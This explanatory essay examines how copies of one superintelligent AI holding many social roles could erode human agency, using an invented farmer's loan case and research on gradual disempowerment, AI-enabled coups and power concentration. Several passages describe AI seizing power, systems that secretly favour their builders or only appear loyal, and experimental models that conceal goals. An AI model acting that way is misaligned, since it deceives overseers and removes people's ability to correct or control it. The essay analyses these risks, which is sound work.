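# A single superintelligent decision-maker and the loss of human agency across social roles

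## How a society divides decisions, and what one AI could take over

Large societies divide decisions among millions of people. A judge rules on a dispute, a vet declares a herd diseased, and a tax official accepts or rejects a return. Each holds a role, a recognised position whose holder makes decisions that others rely on. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could in principle make the decisions in all these roles at once. Writers on AI disagree about whether that would happen, who would be in charge afterwards, and whether people would have lost anything worth keeping.

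Discussions of automation usually focus on what a role produces, such as rulings, diagnoses, loans or wheat. But role-holders also do things that output figures don't measure. They notice local facts that nobody asked them to record, and they use discretion where a rule fits badly. They can refuse an improper order, or at least delay it and tell somebody. Some of them hear appeals against the others' decisions, and nearly all of them train their successors.

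### A farmer in debt

Suppose a dairy farmer has missed a payment on a government loan. A loan officer, a vet, a land inspector and a judge will each have some say in what happens next. The farmer is invented, but the rules come from a real dispute between North Dakota farmers and the Farmers Home Administration, the federal agency that lent to farmers who could not get credit elsewhere. District Judge Van Sickle explained in *Coleman v. Block* (1983) that the agency could postpone payments if the borrower could not pay without undue harm to the family's standard of living, the cause was beyond the borrower's control, and the trouble was temporary. The decision therefore depends heavily on why the farmer's milk income stopped.

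The loan officer sees the accounts and has to interpret them. Under the agency's regulations, a missed payment alone was not a default; the officer also had to consider whether the cause was a lack of diligence, unsound farming or bad luck. An officer who knows the family can tell a careless farmer from a careful one in a bad year. Loan officers today still have "significant discretion", according to a researcher quoted in Vermont Law and Graduate School's *Farmers Face Steep Challenges in USDA Farm Loan Appeals*.

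The vet can tell disease from bad feeding, and sometimes finds a disease nobody was looking for. In early 2024, cows in the Texas Panhandle began eating less and giving thick, gluey milk. Barbara Petersen, a local vet, first suspected the feed. Bacterial cultures turned up nothing unusual, and laboratories ran hundreds of tests. Dead cats provided the clue, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Diligent detective work leads to discovery of HPAI in dairy cattle*. A colleague in New Mexico had mentioned that the barn cats on a client's farm had vanished, and then a dairy owner told Petersen that half of his had died. She sent samples from dead cats, along with milk and blood from the cows, to Drew Magstadt, a former classmate at Iowa State University. The cat and milk samples tested positive for influenza A, and the vets had found the first national outbreak of H5N1 bird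 flu in dairy cattle. A virologist who studies avian influenza told KFF Health News, in *Clues From Bird Flu’s Ground Zero on Dairy Farms*, that a drop in milk would not have suggested an H5N1 test, because cattle were not known to get it. Magstadt thought genetic sequencing would have found the virus eventually, but the field vets' observations led to it sooner. An earlier diagnosis matters to a farmer in debt, because it shows that the farm's trouble has an outside cause when the farmer might otherwise be suspected of bad management.

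The land inspector walks the fields and can report that a failed drain ruined the hay, or that the land would sell for enough to justify carrying the debt for another year. The inspector can also decline to sign the lower valuation that the lender would prefer.

The judge acts last, and from outside the agency. Under the procedure that Van Sickle reviewed, a county official could declare default and freeze the proceeds of a farmer's crops and livestock without telling the farmer beforehand. Notice of a right to appeal came sixty days later. The farmer then had thirty days to ask for a hearing, the agency could take forty-five more to hold it, and a decision generally followed within another thirty. A family could therefore wait about 165 days for an answer with no farm income. Van Sickle called the procedure "woefully inadequate" and ordered the agency to give thirty days' notice, reasons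 and the chance of a hearing before cutting off anyone's income. Part of the reasoning was that the farmer knows best why the farm is failing, so an informed decision has to include the farmer's side.

Human role-holders cannot always be counted on to say no. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Coleman v. Block* describes quotas that required local officials to cut delinquencies by 23 percent, which in most cases they could do only by forcing farmers to liquidate, and foreclosures spiked. *Appealing for Relief* (2024), from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems, reports that an independent division of the Department of Agriculture heard 367 appeals against refusals of direct farm loans between 2009 and 2022, and that farmers won fewer than 18 percent of them. The low success rate could mean that the loan officers were usually right, but the report also found appeal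 officers deferring to questionable refusals. The checks in the farmer's case are weak, but they are useful because they are separate. A judge who was independent of the agency did not give way to the quota, even though the county offices had.

### Four copies of one model

If copies of one model, all with the same trained parameters, did all four jobs, the lender's office, the clinic, the survey department and the court would remain formally separate. Much of the work might well improve. The copies would read every document, work through the night and treat farmers the same way in every county.

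Noticing is the first part of the decision to change. The copy in the clinic works from sensor readings, images and whatever people type in, and no form has a field for missing cats. If cameras cover the barn, the copy might connect the cats with the cows sooner than the vets did. But if the model tends to interpret a drop in milk as a feeding problem, it will do so in the clinic, the loan office and the court. This is correlated error, where the same mistake occurs in many places because the same system makes the decisions. People, by contrast, cannot copy their cognitive abilities to one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws this contrast in arguing that an AI takeover of key decisions would push strongly towards centralisation.

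*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes AI systems both restricting officials' discretion and influencing how officials use what remains. If copies of one AI held every official post, discretion would become a setting in the model. Whoever adjusted its leniency would adjust it for every county at once, and no local officer who knew a family could bend a rule for them.

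If one AI replaces a human service, it either carries out an order everywhere or refuses it everywhere. If the ministry sent the 23 percent quota to a human service again, the order would pass through hundreds of offices, and even if most complied, one supervisor might stall and another might call a lawyer. A single AI that reliably refused unlawful orders would do better than the county offices of the early 1980s. But if it failed to refuse, nobody inside the process would be left to object. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) relays a related concern from earlier research on disobedient machines, that a digitalised environment might remove the ability of every agent in it, including humans, to disobey.

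The appeal would also suffer if a second copy of the model heard it, because that copy would weigh the same evidence in the same way. When the North Dakota order, which already covered the whole country, became permanent in 1984, it barred anyone actively involved in the decision to liquidate from presiding at the farmer's hearing, as Krenz reported in *United States Agricultural Finance* (1984). A second copy would satisfy the letter of that rule because it would not have worked on the loan file. The farmer could still fill a gap in the record, say by adding a laboratory report, and the answer might change. But the same model would judge any objection to how it weighs the record.

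When copies of the AI do the job, people also stop learning it. Petersen could send her samples to a pathologist she trusted because the two had trained together. After a generation of relying on copies, few people may be able to tell whether the AI in the clinic is right.

### Authority, influence and power

The county official with a quota to meet had the legal right to decide whether to liquidate a farm, but the people who set the quota largely settled the result. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They trace real authority to who holds the information. A person can lose real authority, also called effective influence, while keeping the title, the office and the power to sign. After a rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors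 used court eunuchs to carry urgent military orders, bypassing a slow civil service. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), the eunuchs came to choose which reports reached the throne first, and so which problems counted as urgent, though the emperor's right to decide never changed.

Power is a wider notion, which Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. An indebted farmer has very little power by that measure. Yet nine such farmers brought the case that stopped the agency's practice nationwide, and Congress later rewrote the law on notice. They had human agency, which is people's real ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions that govern their lives.

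*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human agency as a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this ability without doing everything themselves, supervising every action or understanding every component. Delegation alone therefore does not reduce their agency, so long as they can take the work back. The paper reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, which is much harder to show than heavy reliance on machines.

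### Who would be in charge

If copies of one model filled most roles in most countries, the most concentrated form authority could take is what the philosopher Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he allows that elected representatives might set a singleton's goals. People could therefore keep their agency under a singleton. They could also lose it without one, for example if one country handed its lending and court decisions to a single model while its rivals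 did not.

People who worry about "AI taking over" may have any of three outcomes in mind. It helps to ask who could restore the farmer's income under each.

In one outcome the AI itself holds authority. No person can overrule the refusal, and the farmer can appeal only to the system that made it. People might have given the AI this authority deliberately, or it might have seized control against their wishes. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that the people living under it would hardly notice from day to day, so such a system need not look like a tyranny or even a government.

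In another, a few people command the AI. They could restore the farmer's income, but the farmer has no way to make them do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. An AI workforce loyal to one person would end that dependence. Stead and Hobbs list two ways such a leader's position could become entrenched: the leader no longer needs a ruling coalition of generals and senior officials, and the population can no longer apply pressure by withholding labour or military service. Alignment, the property of an AI system that reliably does what its developers or users intend, offers no protection here, because a perfectly aligned system would do what those few people intended.

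The remaining outcome is drift, in which nobody is in charge. The lender adopted the model to cut costs, the court to clear a backlog, and the ministry because the court had. Each could lawfully switch it off, but doing so alone would be too damaging, and every office tells the farmer that the decision came from the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of how such a process might run across an economy, a culture and a state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises scenarios of this family, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it, so drift is easy to overlook if one assumes that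 lost control must pass to someone else. The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a finance ministry may be entirely in control of its loan book while the borrowers have lost control of their farms.

One outcome can also lead to another. Forethought considers a coup whose leaders rely on AI systems that only appear loyal. The leaders might rule for a while before the systems displace them.

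As of December 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence in the sense above, and no single system holds final authority over a country's courts, lenders, clinics and land offices, let alone the world's. The strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and more than a billion people use AI in some form. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. Sienicki and Sienicki observe, however, that a system can excel at mathematics or programming and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it.

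### The three views

One view is that people will lose power once institutions can do without them. Its holders fear gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture without any seizure of power. They doubt that governments would keep listening to farmers and soldiers they no longer needed. Another view is that a wiser system should decide. If a model would have found the virus in a week and spared the family 165 days without income, then keeping four fallible people in their posts also harms people. This view conflicts with the ideal of non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power over them, however kindly they use it. A third view is that people will keep most roles whatever machines can do, because of law, cost and the wish to deal with a human being.

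Much of the disagreement is about facts. The views differ on whether competition would leave one system deciding or many, and whether any system could learn what the vets learned from the cats. They also differ on whether rulers have served their people only because they needed them, whether a judge who signs a machine's draft is still deciding anything, and whether people who stop making judgements keep the ability to make them. Evidence couldn't settle all of the disagreement, because people who agreed on every fact could still differ on whether a farmer who always gets the right answer from a system nobody can overrule has lost something.

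## The view that people lose power once institutions can do without them

People who hold this view argue that governments, companies and armies have treated ordinary people tolerably well largely because these institutions needed them to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and obey the law without constant policing. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. The paper sets out the argument at length and argues that the good treatment would probably not last if machines could supply everything that institutions now get from people, and supply it more cheaply.

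The North Dakota farmers' case fits the claim reasonably well. Nine indebted farmers stopped a federal agency's practice, and Congress later changed the law. At the time, farmers grew the country's food and had votes. If machines grew the food, farmers would have only their votes, and much of the argument is about how long votes alone would give them any power.

### Why institutions have served people

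In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep an economy or a state working in their favour. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or give money to a cause. They also do so unintentionally, because they do the work and make the small decisions, and their own needs and scruples affect how they do both. Kulveit and colleagues call both kinds of influence "alignment", a word usually applied to AI systems. They suspect that the unintended kind matters more, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

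The argument doesn't require institutions to be good. Markets have long served human traffickers, and states have murdered their own citizens. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Duvenaud says that human control over states is already very weak, most obviously in places like North Korea. Institutions' dependence on people has nevertheless limited how bad things get, and AI could remove that limit. A movement that destroys its followers eventually has none left, and a totalitarian ruler still needs people to staff the security service.

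### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of national output, and around 60 percent of output has gone to labour for over a century. People are therefore on both sides of most transactions. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of a customer in a rich country who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas each found the work worth doing. The customer has the money because somebody finds the customer's own work worth paying for.

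Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. A calculator still needs somebody who knows what to calculate. An AI that can also decide what to calculate leaves workers with no obvious tasks to move to, a point that Kulveit and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz.

Firms would have several reasons to replace people with AI. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets the AI decide. An expert takes years to train, whereas another copy of an AI costs only the computing power to run it. Employing people also means paying social security contributions and obeying minimum wage and safety laws, while AI brings few equivalent costs. Expectations also speed up the switch. Once students and employers expect a machine to take over a skill, they stop paying for people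 to learn it. The skill then becomes scarce before the machine has fully replaced it, which increases employers' need for the machine.

Wages might rise for a while as machines took over more tasks. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken the last tasks. A few years of rising wages would therefore be equally consistent with this view and with the view that people will keep most roles.

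As the share of income going to wages falls, the share going to owners of capital rises. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that capital is far more unequally distributed than labour. Nearly every adult can work, but comparatively few own much that earns an income.

The loss of economic influence could be relative or absolute. As a hypothetical example of relative loss, suppose American households doubled their spending while the economy grew a hundredfold. Their share of output would fall from 70 percent to 1.4 percent. The average household would be twice as rich, but hardly any large firm would need its business. In the absolute version, businesses run by AI would bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until some people could not afford necessities. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects a long comfortable period first, perhaps with luxury apartments for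 everyone, because basic resources would become scarce again only after the machine economy had doubled many times.

Wiblin objected that people would own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings, who once had absolute power, ended up as figureheads. He thinks owners who neither produce anything nor understand the economy they own would be in a similar position, and that those running it would have little reason to respect their property. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and conceded that people might capture "some small rent forever". By his account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the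 example is much stronger evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would become destitute.

### The state

Citizens pay a state's taxes, serve as its soldiers and police, and run its courts and offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers what happens as AI replaces them in each of these roles. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens learn more and earn more. If most revenue came from companies running AI, the government might gain more from a new data centre than from a new school.

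Soldiers and police restrain a government because it would be risky to mistreat the part of the population they come from, and because any of them may refuse an order. Machines have no such ties to the population, and whether they refuse an order depends on how they were trained. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before a crowd gathers, which would weaken the threat of revolt that subjects have always had.

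In courts and offices, the restraint comes from the people who apply rules to particular cases, as the county loan officers did, because they can bend those rules. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that using AI to draft and interpret legislation could make the law so complex that citizens would need another AI to find out what it required of them.

Governments would have good reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI. Doing so might well reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services, and a country that kept people in its ministries and army could fall behind a rival that did not. Rulers would also have a self-serving reason, since AI officials, as long as somebody controls them, never build power bases of their own or object on grounds of conscience.

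Elections could continue while people lost power. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, so they would keep their formal authority but lose effective influence. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI and thinks voters may feel better represented at first. He predicts that candidates would promise to keep humans in charge, then find in office that competition had left them no workable way to do it.

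Duvenaud also argues that governments can tolerate disruptive protest today partly because most people have to be at work. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing but free time, he told Wiblin, a state that let them all agitate freely would collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since it seems to make people more troublesome than ever just as they are losing power. Duvenaud agreed and said the trouble would provoke a crackdown. A government that no longer needed people to travel to work would also lose a practical reason for letting them move about freely.

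Liberal habits might weaken among citizens too. Earning a living does not take anything from one's neighbours. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed pot, one person's gain would be another's loss, and a neighbour with a persuasive case for a larger payment would be a threat. Duvenaud conceded that this argument is not decisive, because people might campaign together for a bigger pot, which would benefit them all.

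### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed human minds to spread. Useful ones such as recipes, crafts and currency spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but customs that ruined a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others.

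AI systems can write songs and essays, recommend them, and increasingly read them. An idea could then spread because machines can easily process it and pass it on, regardless of its effect on people. Nobody would need to force this on anyone, since few people have a friend with unlimited patience, and AI companions, tutors and therapists can cheaply imitate one at any hour.

The best concrete case in *Gradual Disempowerment* is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes slipped into a volatile, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. A pattern from one model had spread to others through human culture. It did little harm, though, and developers now usually adjust their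 products to prevent it, which suggests that people can still control such effects when they notice them.

Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. AI could produce subtler versions faster than people learn to recognise them, and that speed may matter more than the content. The paper compares the milder outcome to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate art and wider audiences, yet have little influence on the states around them. Human culture as a whole might flourish and be marginal in the same way.

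Culture is the least developed part of the case. Statistical offices publish labour's share of income, but there is no agreed measure of how well a culture serves the people in it.

### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture influence one another in ways that can do harm as easily as good. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent its profits for decades on shaping both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more of them, and the resulting laws would make it richer still.

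Attempts to fix this can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, it deals with poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. A farmer who had lost the farm to an automated competitor would live on a government payment, and would have to take any complaint about the payment to the government that made it. Public opinion might be a weak check on that government, because AI would by then be producing much of what the public reads. If the state policed that material, it would gain power over what citizens know. Each answer is sensible on its own, but each hands the job of protecting people to another institution that is itself coming to need them less.

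All of this can happen without a conspiracy. Companies that build AI already have a financial reason to resist some regulation, states compete over AI research, and some people who love a chatbot are trying to reduce the stigma. Kulveit and colleagues use examples like these to support the idea of mutual reinforcement. The examples make it plausible that losses would spread from one domain to another, but they don't show how fast.

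### Why aligned AI would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator intended, because the operators are under pressure.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Two banks lend to farmers, and each makes a profit of 3 while both employ human loan officers. If only one bank automates, it makes 5 and its rival makes nothing. If both automate, competition reduces their profits to 2 each. Each bank asks its perfectly aligned AI what to do, and the AI correctly recommends automating, because the bank will make 5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps its loan officers, and 2 instead of nothing if its rival automates. Both banks end up worse off than when they started, and farmers have no loan officer to talk to, even though neither AI malfunctioned or disobeyed.

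A law that bound both banks would get them out of the trap, so the argument also depends on such laws failing. Kulveit and colleagues expect many to fail, because businesses that profit from automation would lobby against them and a government that slowed its own economy would fall behind its rivals.

The model also leaves out whose intentions count. Most people do not own a powerful AI that acts for them. Companies and governments build the strongest systems, and an AI that faithfully serves a company serves people only as far as the company does. Some alignment researchers hope that future AI, once aligned, will work out how to keep people in power. By then, however, the organisations directing the AI may have less reason to ask it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome it describes, though it suggests places to begin.

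### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to natural resource wealth. Some states with large oil or mineral revenues neglect their citizens because the rulers have little need to tax anybody's work, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government and large company in the same position. Income would come from machines, so powerful people would lose their incentive to invest in everyone else.

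Drago and Laine's account begins inside the firm, with a process they call pyramid replacement. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than a junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee. At first, most firms would hire fewer juniors rather than lay anyone off, and the bottom layer would shrink as existing juniors moved up. Then a recession or a bad quarter would give managers a reason to lay people off. With each better generation of AI, the same thing would happen one layer higher, until only the top executives were left. In a few firms, the board might replace them too, though Drago and Laine mark this last step as their most speculative.

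Replacing the most junior workers first would meet little resistance early on, because people who were never hired have no union or colleagues to speak up for them. It would also cut off the supply of experienced staff, since today's beginners would have run the firm in twenty years.

Drago and Laine argue that even exceptional talent would then no longer help people rise, so social mobility would end and wealth would stay with those who already have it. Capital, natural resources and control of AI would matter far more than anything a person can do. The powerful would then have an incentive to break the social contract, and most people would lose their influence, either gradually or suddenly.

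Some proponents of this view say that regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high costs, among other things, could slow the replacement of workers. Robots lag behind office software, and some senior jobs depend on prestige or on dealing with people. They also argue that the outcome is not inevitable, and propose building technology that keeps people economically useful. Economists and sociologists have deeper objections to the forecast of mass replacement.

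The analogy with oil-rich states may understate the danger of AI, because oil money replaces only taxes. An oil-rich ruler still has to keep some soldiers and officials content, whereas capable enough AI could replace them too. How badly oil wealth has served citizens has to be judged from historical evidence, and countries with oil differ a great deal.

### The sudden version

Power today is uneven but widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Rose Hadshar, the researcher who wrote it, fears that a small elite could gain effective control of the world's political and economic decisions. She told the interviewer Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes deserve attention as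 well as deliberate power grabs.

Hadshar also wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. They start from the same premise, that rulers have needed people, and consider what someone might deliberately do once rulers no longer need them. They identify three risk factors, all of which depend on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the report appeared in April 2025.

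The most direct route to a seizure of power is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president or general has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, whereas developers could train AI staff to be loyal. The report describes scenarios in which the conditions for a coup could arise before anyone decides to attempt one. In one, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to deploy military robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity.

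An AI system might also appear to serve the public while secretly favouring whoever built it, and if it helped to build its successors, it might pass that loyalty on. Researchers have made experimental models that conceal a goal until they have an opportunity to act on it. These experiments do not show whether a company could get such a system past the scrutiny that armies and governments would presumably apply.

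The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. The leading companies are currently close together, and Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. A lead of that size matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up AI research.

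Cotra's worry depends heavily on how sharply AI progress accelerates. If capability doubles every D months, which is a large simplification, a company with a lead of L months is ahead of its rivals by a factor of 2 to the power L/D. A three-month lead gives a factor of about 1.2 if capability doubles every twelve months, 8 if it doubles every month, and roughly 64 if it doubles every two weeks. With the larger leads, police and armed forces might have no protection from the leading company's AI except that same AI.

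In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare their scenario with the more familiar fear that AI itself will take over. Both start with people building superhuman AI. In the familiar scenario, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in theirs a small group controls the AI and uses it to seize power. Solving alignment would address the risk of AI takeover, but it could make it easier for a small group to take power. They believe that early precautions could reduce the risk of such a seizure to very low levels.

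### Two forecasts

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast published under a pseudonym in late November 2026, gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of that risk. The two main routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders are involved in only about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra is less confident about that protection, since a sudden enough jump in capability might leave the government unable to respond. How fast AI improves once it helps with its own development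 therefore matters a good deal to both.

The 23 percent rests on judgement. As nonplus explains, the ranges are wide, and they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a forecaster's opinions consistent, but it adds no evidence about the world. The figure also assumes both superintelligence and solved alignment this century. A reader who gave that combination an even chance would get about 11.5 percent from these routes, and one who gave it a 20 percent chance would get less than 5 percent.

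Duvenaud's figure is far higher. He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. He defines doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are dead. His estimate does not assume that alignment is solved. He thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment partly happens, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover occurs. His total therefore includes disasters that the 23 percent excludes by assumption.

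The two forecasts also count different outcomes as bad. If twenty people took control of the world and governed it kindly, that would count towards the 23 percent but not necessarily as doom. If competing machines gradually replaced humanity with no person in charge, Duvenaud would call it doom and nonplus would not count it. Both forecasts could be right, and their average would have no clear meaning.

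Most of Duvenaud's pessimism depends on a value judgement. He said his figure would drop to 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, even one in which people like him had no part. The remaining 5 or 10 percent would reflect his fear of a stable, dominant power with mostly the wrong values. Somebody could therefore accept his whole forecast and still disagree that it would be a catastrophe. He also called himself an amateur in the social sciences and said he hoped to provoke historians, economists and sociologists into doing the job better.

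### What would have to be true

The gradual version goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. AI becomes able to do nearly everything that institutions now need from people, including physical work, soldiering and the exercise of judgement, and does it more cheaply.
2. Institutions actually make the switch, despite laws that reserve roles for people and customers who prefer a human being.
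3. Need was a large part of the reason why institutions served people. If law, habit and conscience did most of the work, they might go on doing it.
4. People fail to turn the power they still have into a lasting claim, for instance through ownership of AI companies or a guaranteed income that no government can withdraw.
5. Losses in the economy, the state and culture feed one another faster than people can organise against them.
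6. By the time people want their influence back, they have no realistic means of recovering it.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each of the six premises is likely. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about 53 percent; at 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. Duvenaud's 70 percent would require a chance of roughly 94 percent for each premise if it rested on this argument alone, but his figure also includes abrupt takeovers by AI. The premises support one another to some extent. For example, if AI did everything more cheaply, the pressure to adopt it would be very strong. Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities as though they were unrelated would therefore make the conclusion seem less likely than it is.

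For a coup, AI would have to replace only the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a usurper now needs. Farmers, nurses and shopkeepers could keep their jobs. The AI systems would have to obey a small group, openly or in secret, and everyone else would have to lack comparable systems or be unable to use them in time to stop the coup. Culture would not have to change beforehand, and people could still be earning good wages when it happened.

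## The view that a wiser system should decide

Kulveit, Duvenaud, Drago and Laine all regard the loss of human influence as a harm to prevent. Others think it could be an improvement. They argue that if an AI system made fewer mistakes than judges, doctors and officials, keeping those people in charge would cause avoidable harm, mostly to patients and defendants. Philosophers have debated since Plato's time whether the wise should rule. Superintelligence revives the debate because critics have usually objected that nobody is wise enough, and a superintelligent system might be.

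### What people might gain

The simplest argument is that a wiser system would make fewer errors. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, cites a study of New York bail decisions in which an algorithm could have cut crime by at least 14.4 percent while jailing as many defendants as the judges did. Hasday also suggests that a machine could be more accurate than any single judge by reproducing the majority view of all qualified judges. For example, if each of nine judges is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, but any prejudice that all nine share will remain in the majority view.

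Supporters also argue that a single system would treat people more equally. A loan officer who can bend a rule for a family he knows can also refuse to bend it for a family he dislikes, and neither family may ever learn why. Copies of one model would apply the same standard to both. An auditor could check this by running the same application through the system twice, changing only the applicant's name, which wouldn't work with a loan officer who remembers the first application. However, a consistent system can still be unfair, because it repeats any prejudice it has across its decisions.

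Expert advice is also scarce, and a model could make it more widely available because copies are cheap. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a medical model that the company is developing with Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the hope of bringing expert knowledge to millions more people. Mayo will use the model first in its own hospitals, where patients already see excellent doctors, so the wider benefit has yet to be realized.

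In his 2005 essay, Bostrom argued that a good singleton, a single authority at the top, could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve. For example, two hostile states might both prefer a world without a new weapon, yet each builds it because it cannot trust the other to hold back. A singleton has no rival to race against. The drawback is that nobody could rescue the world from a bad singleton.

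Suppose, for illustration, that rival states run a 0.2 percent risk each year of a war that ends civilisation, while a singleton carries a one-off risk of an equally bad and permanent outcome. Over a century the yearly risk adds up to about 18 percent, so the singleton is safer only if its own risk is lower than that. Over five centuries the risk from rivalry reaches about 63 percent, so people who care about the very distant future might accept a much riskier singleton than people who are thinking of their grandchildren. The comparison is biased towards the singleton because it leaves out treaties and other ways for states to reduce the danger while staying independent.

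### MAI-DxO

The clearest example so far of an AI system that seems to have better judgement than professionals is in medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Most earlier medical AI analyzed all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO instead decides what to ask, which tests to order and whether the results call for more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

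An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

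To test the system, the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a woman of 29 whose sore throat and bleeding have not responded to antibiotics, and can ask questions and order tests before giving a single final diagnosis. A separate AI model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model marks the diagnosis out of five, using criteria that physicians wrote. A mark of four is enough to count as correct, because the patient's treatment would hardly change.

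MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. A version designed to save money scored 81 percent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

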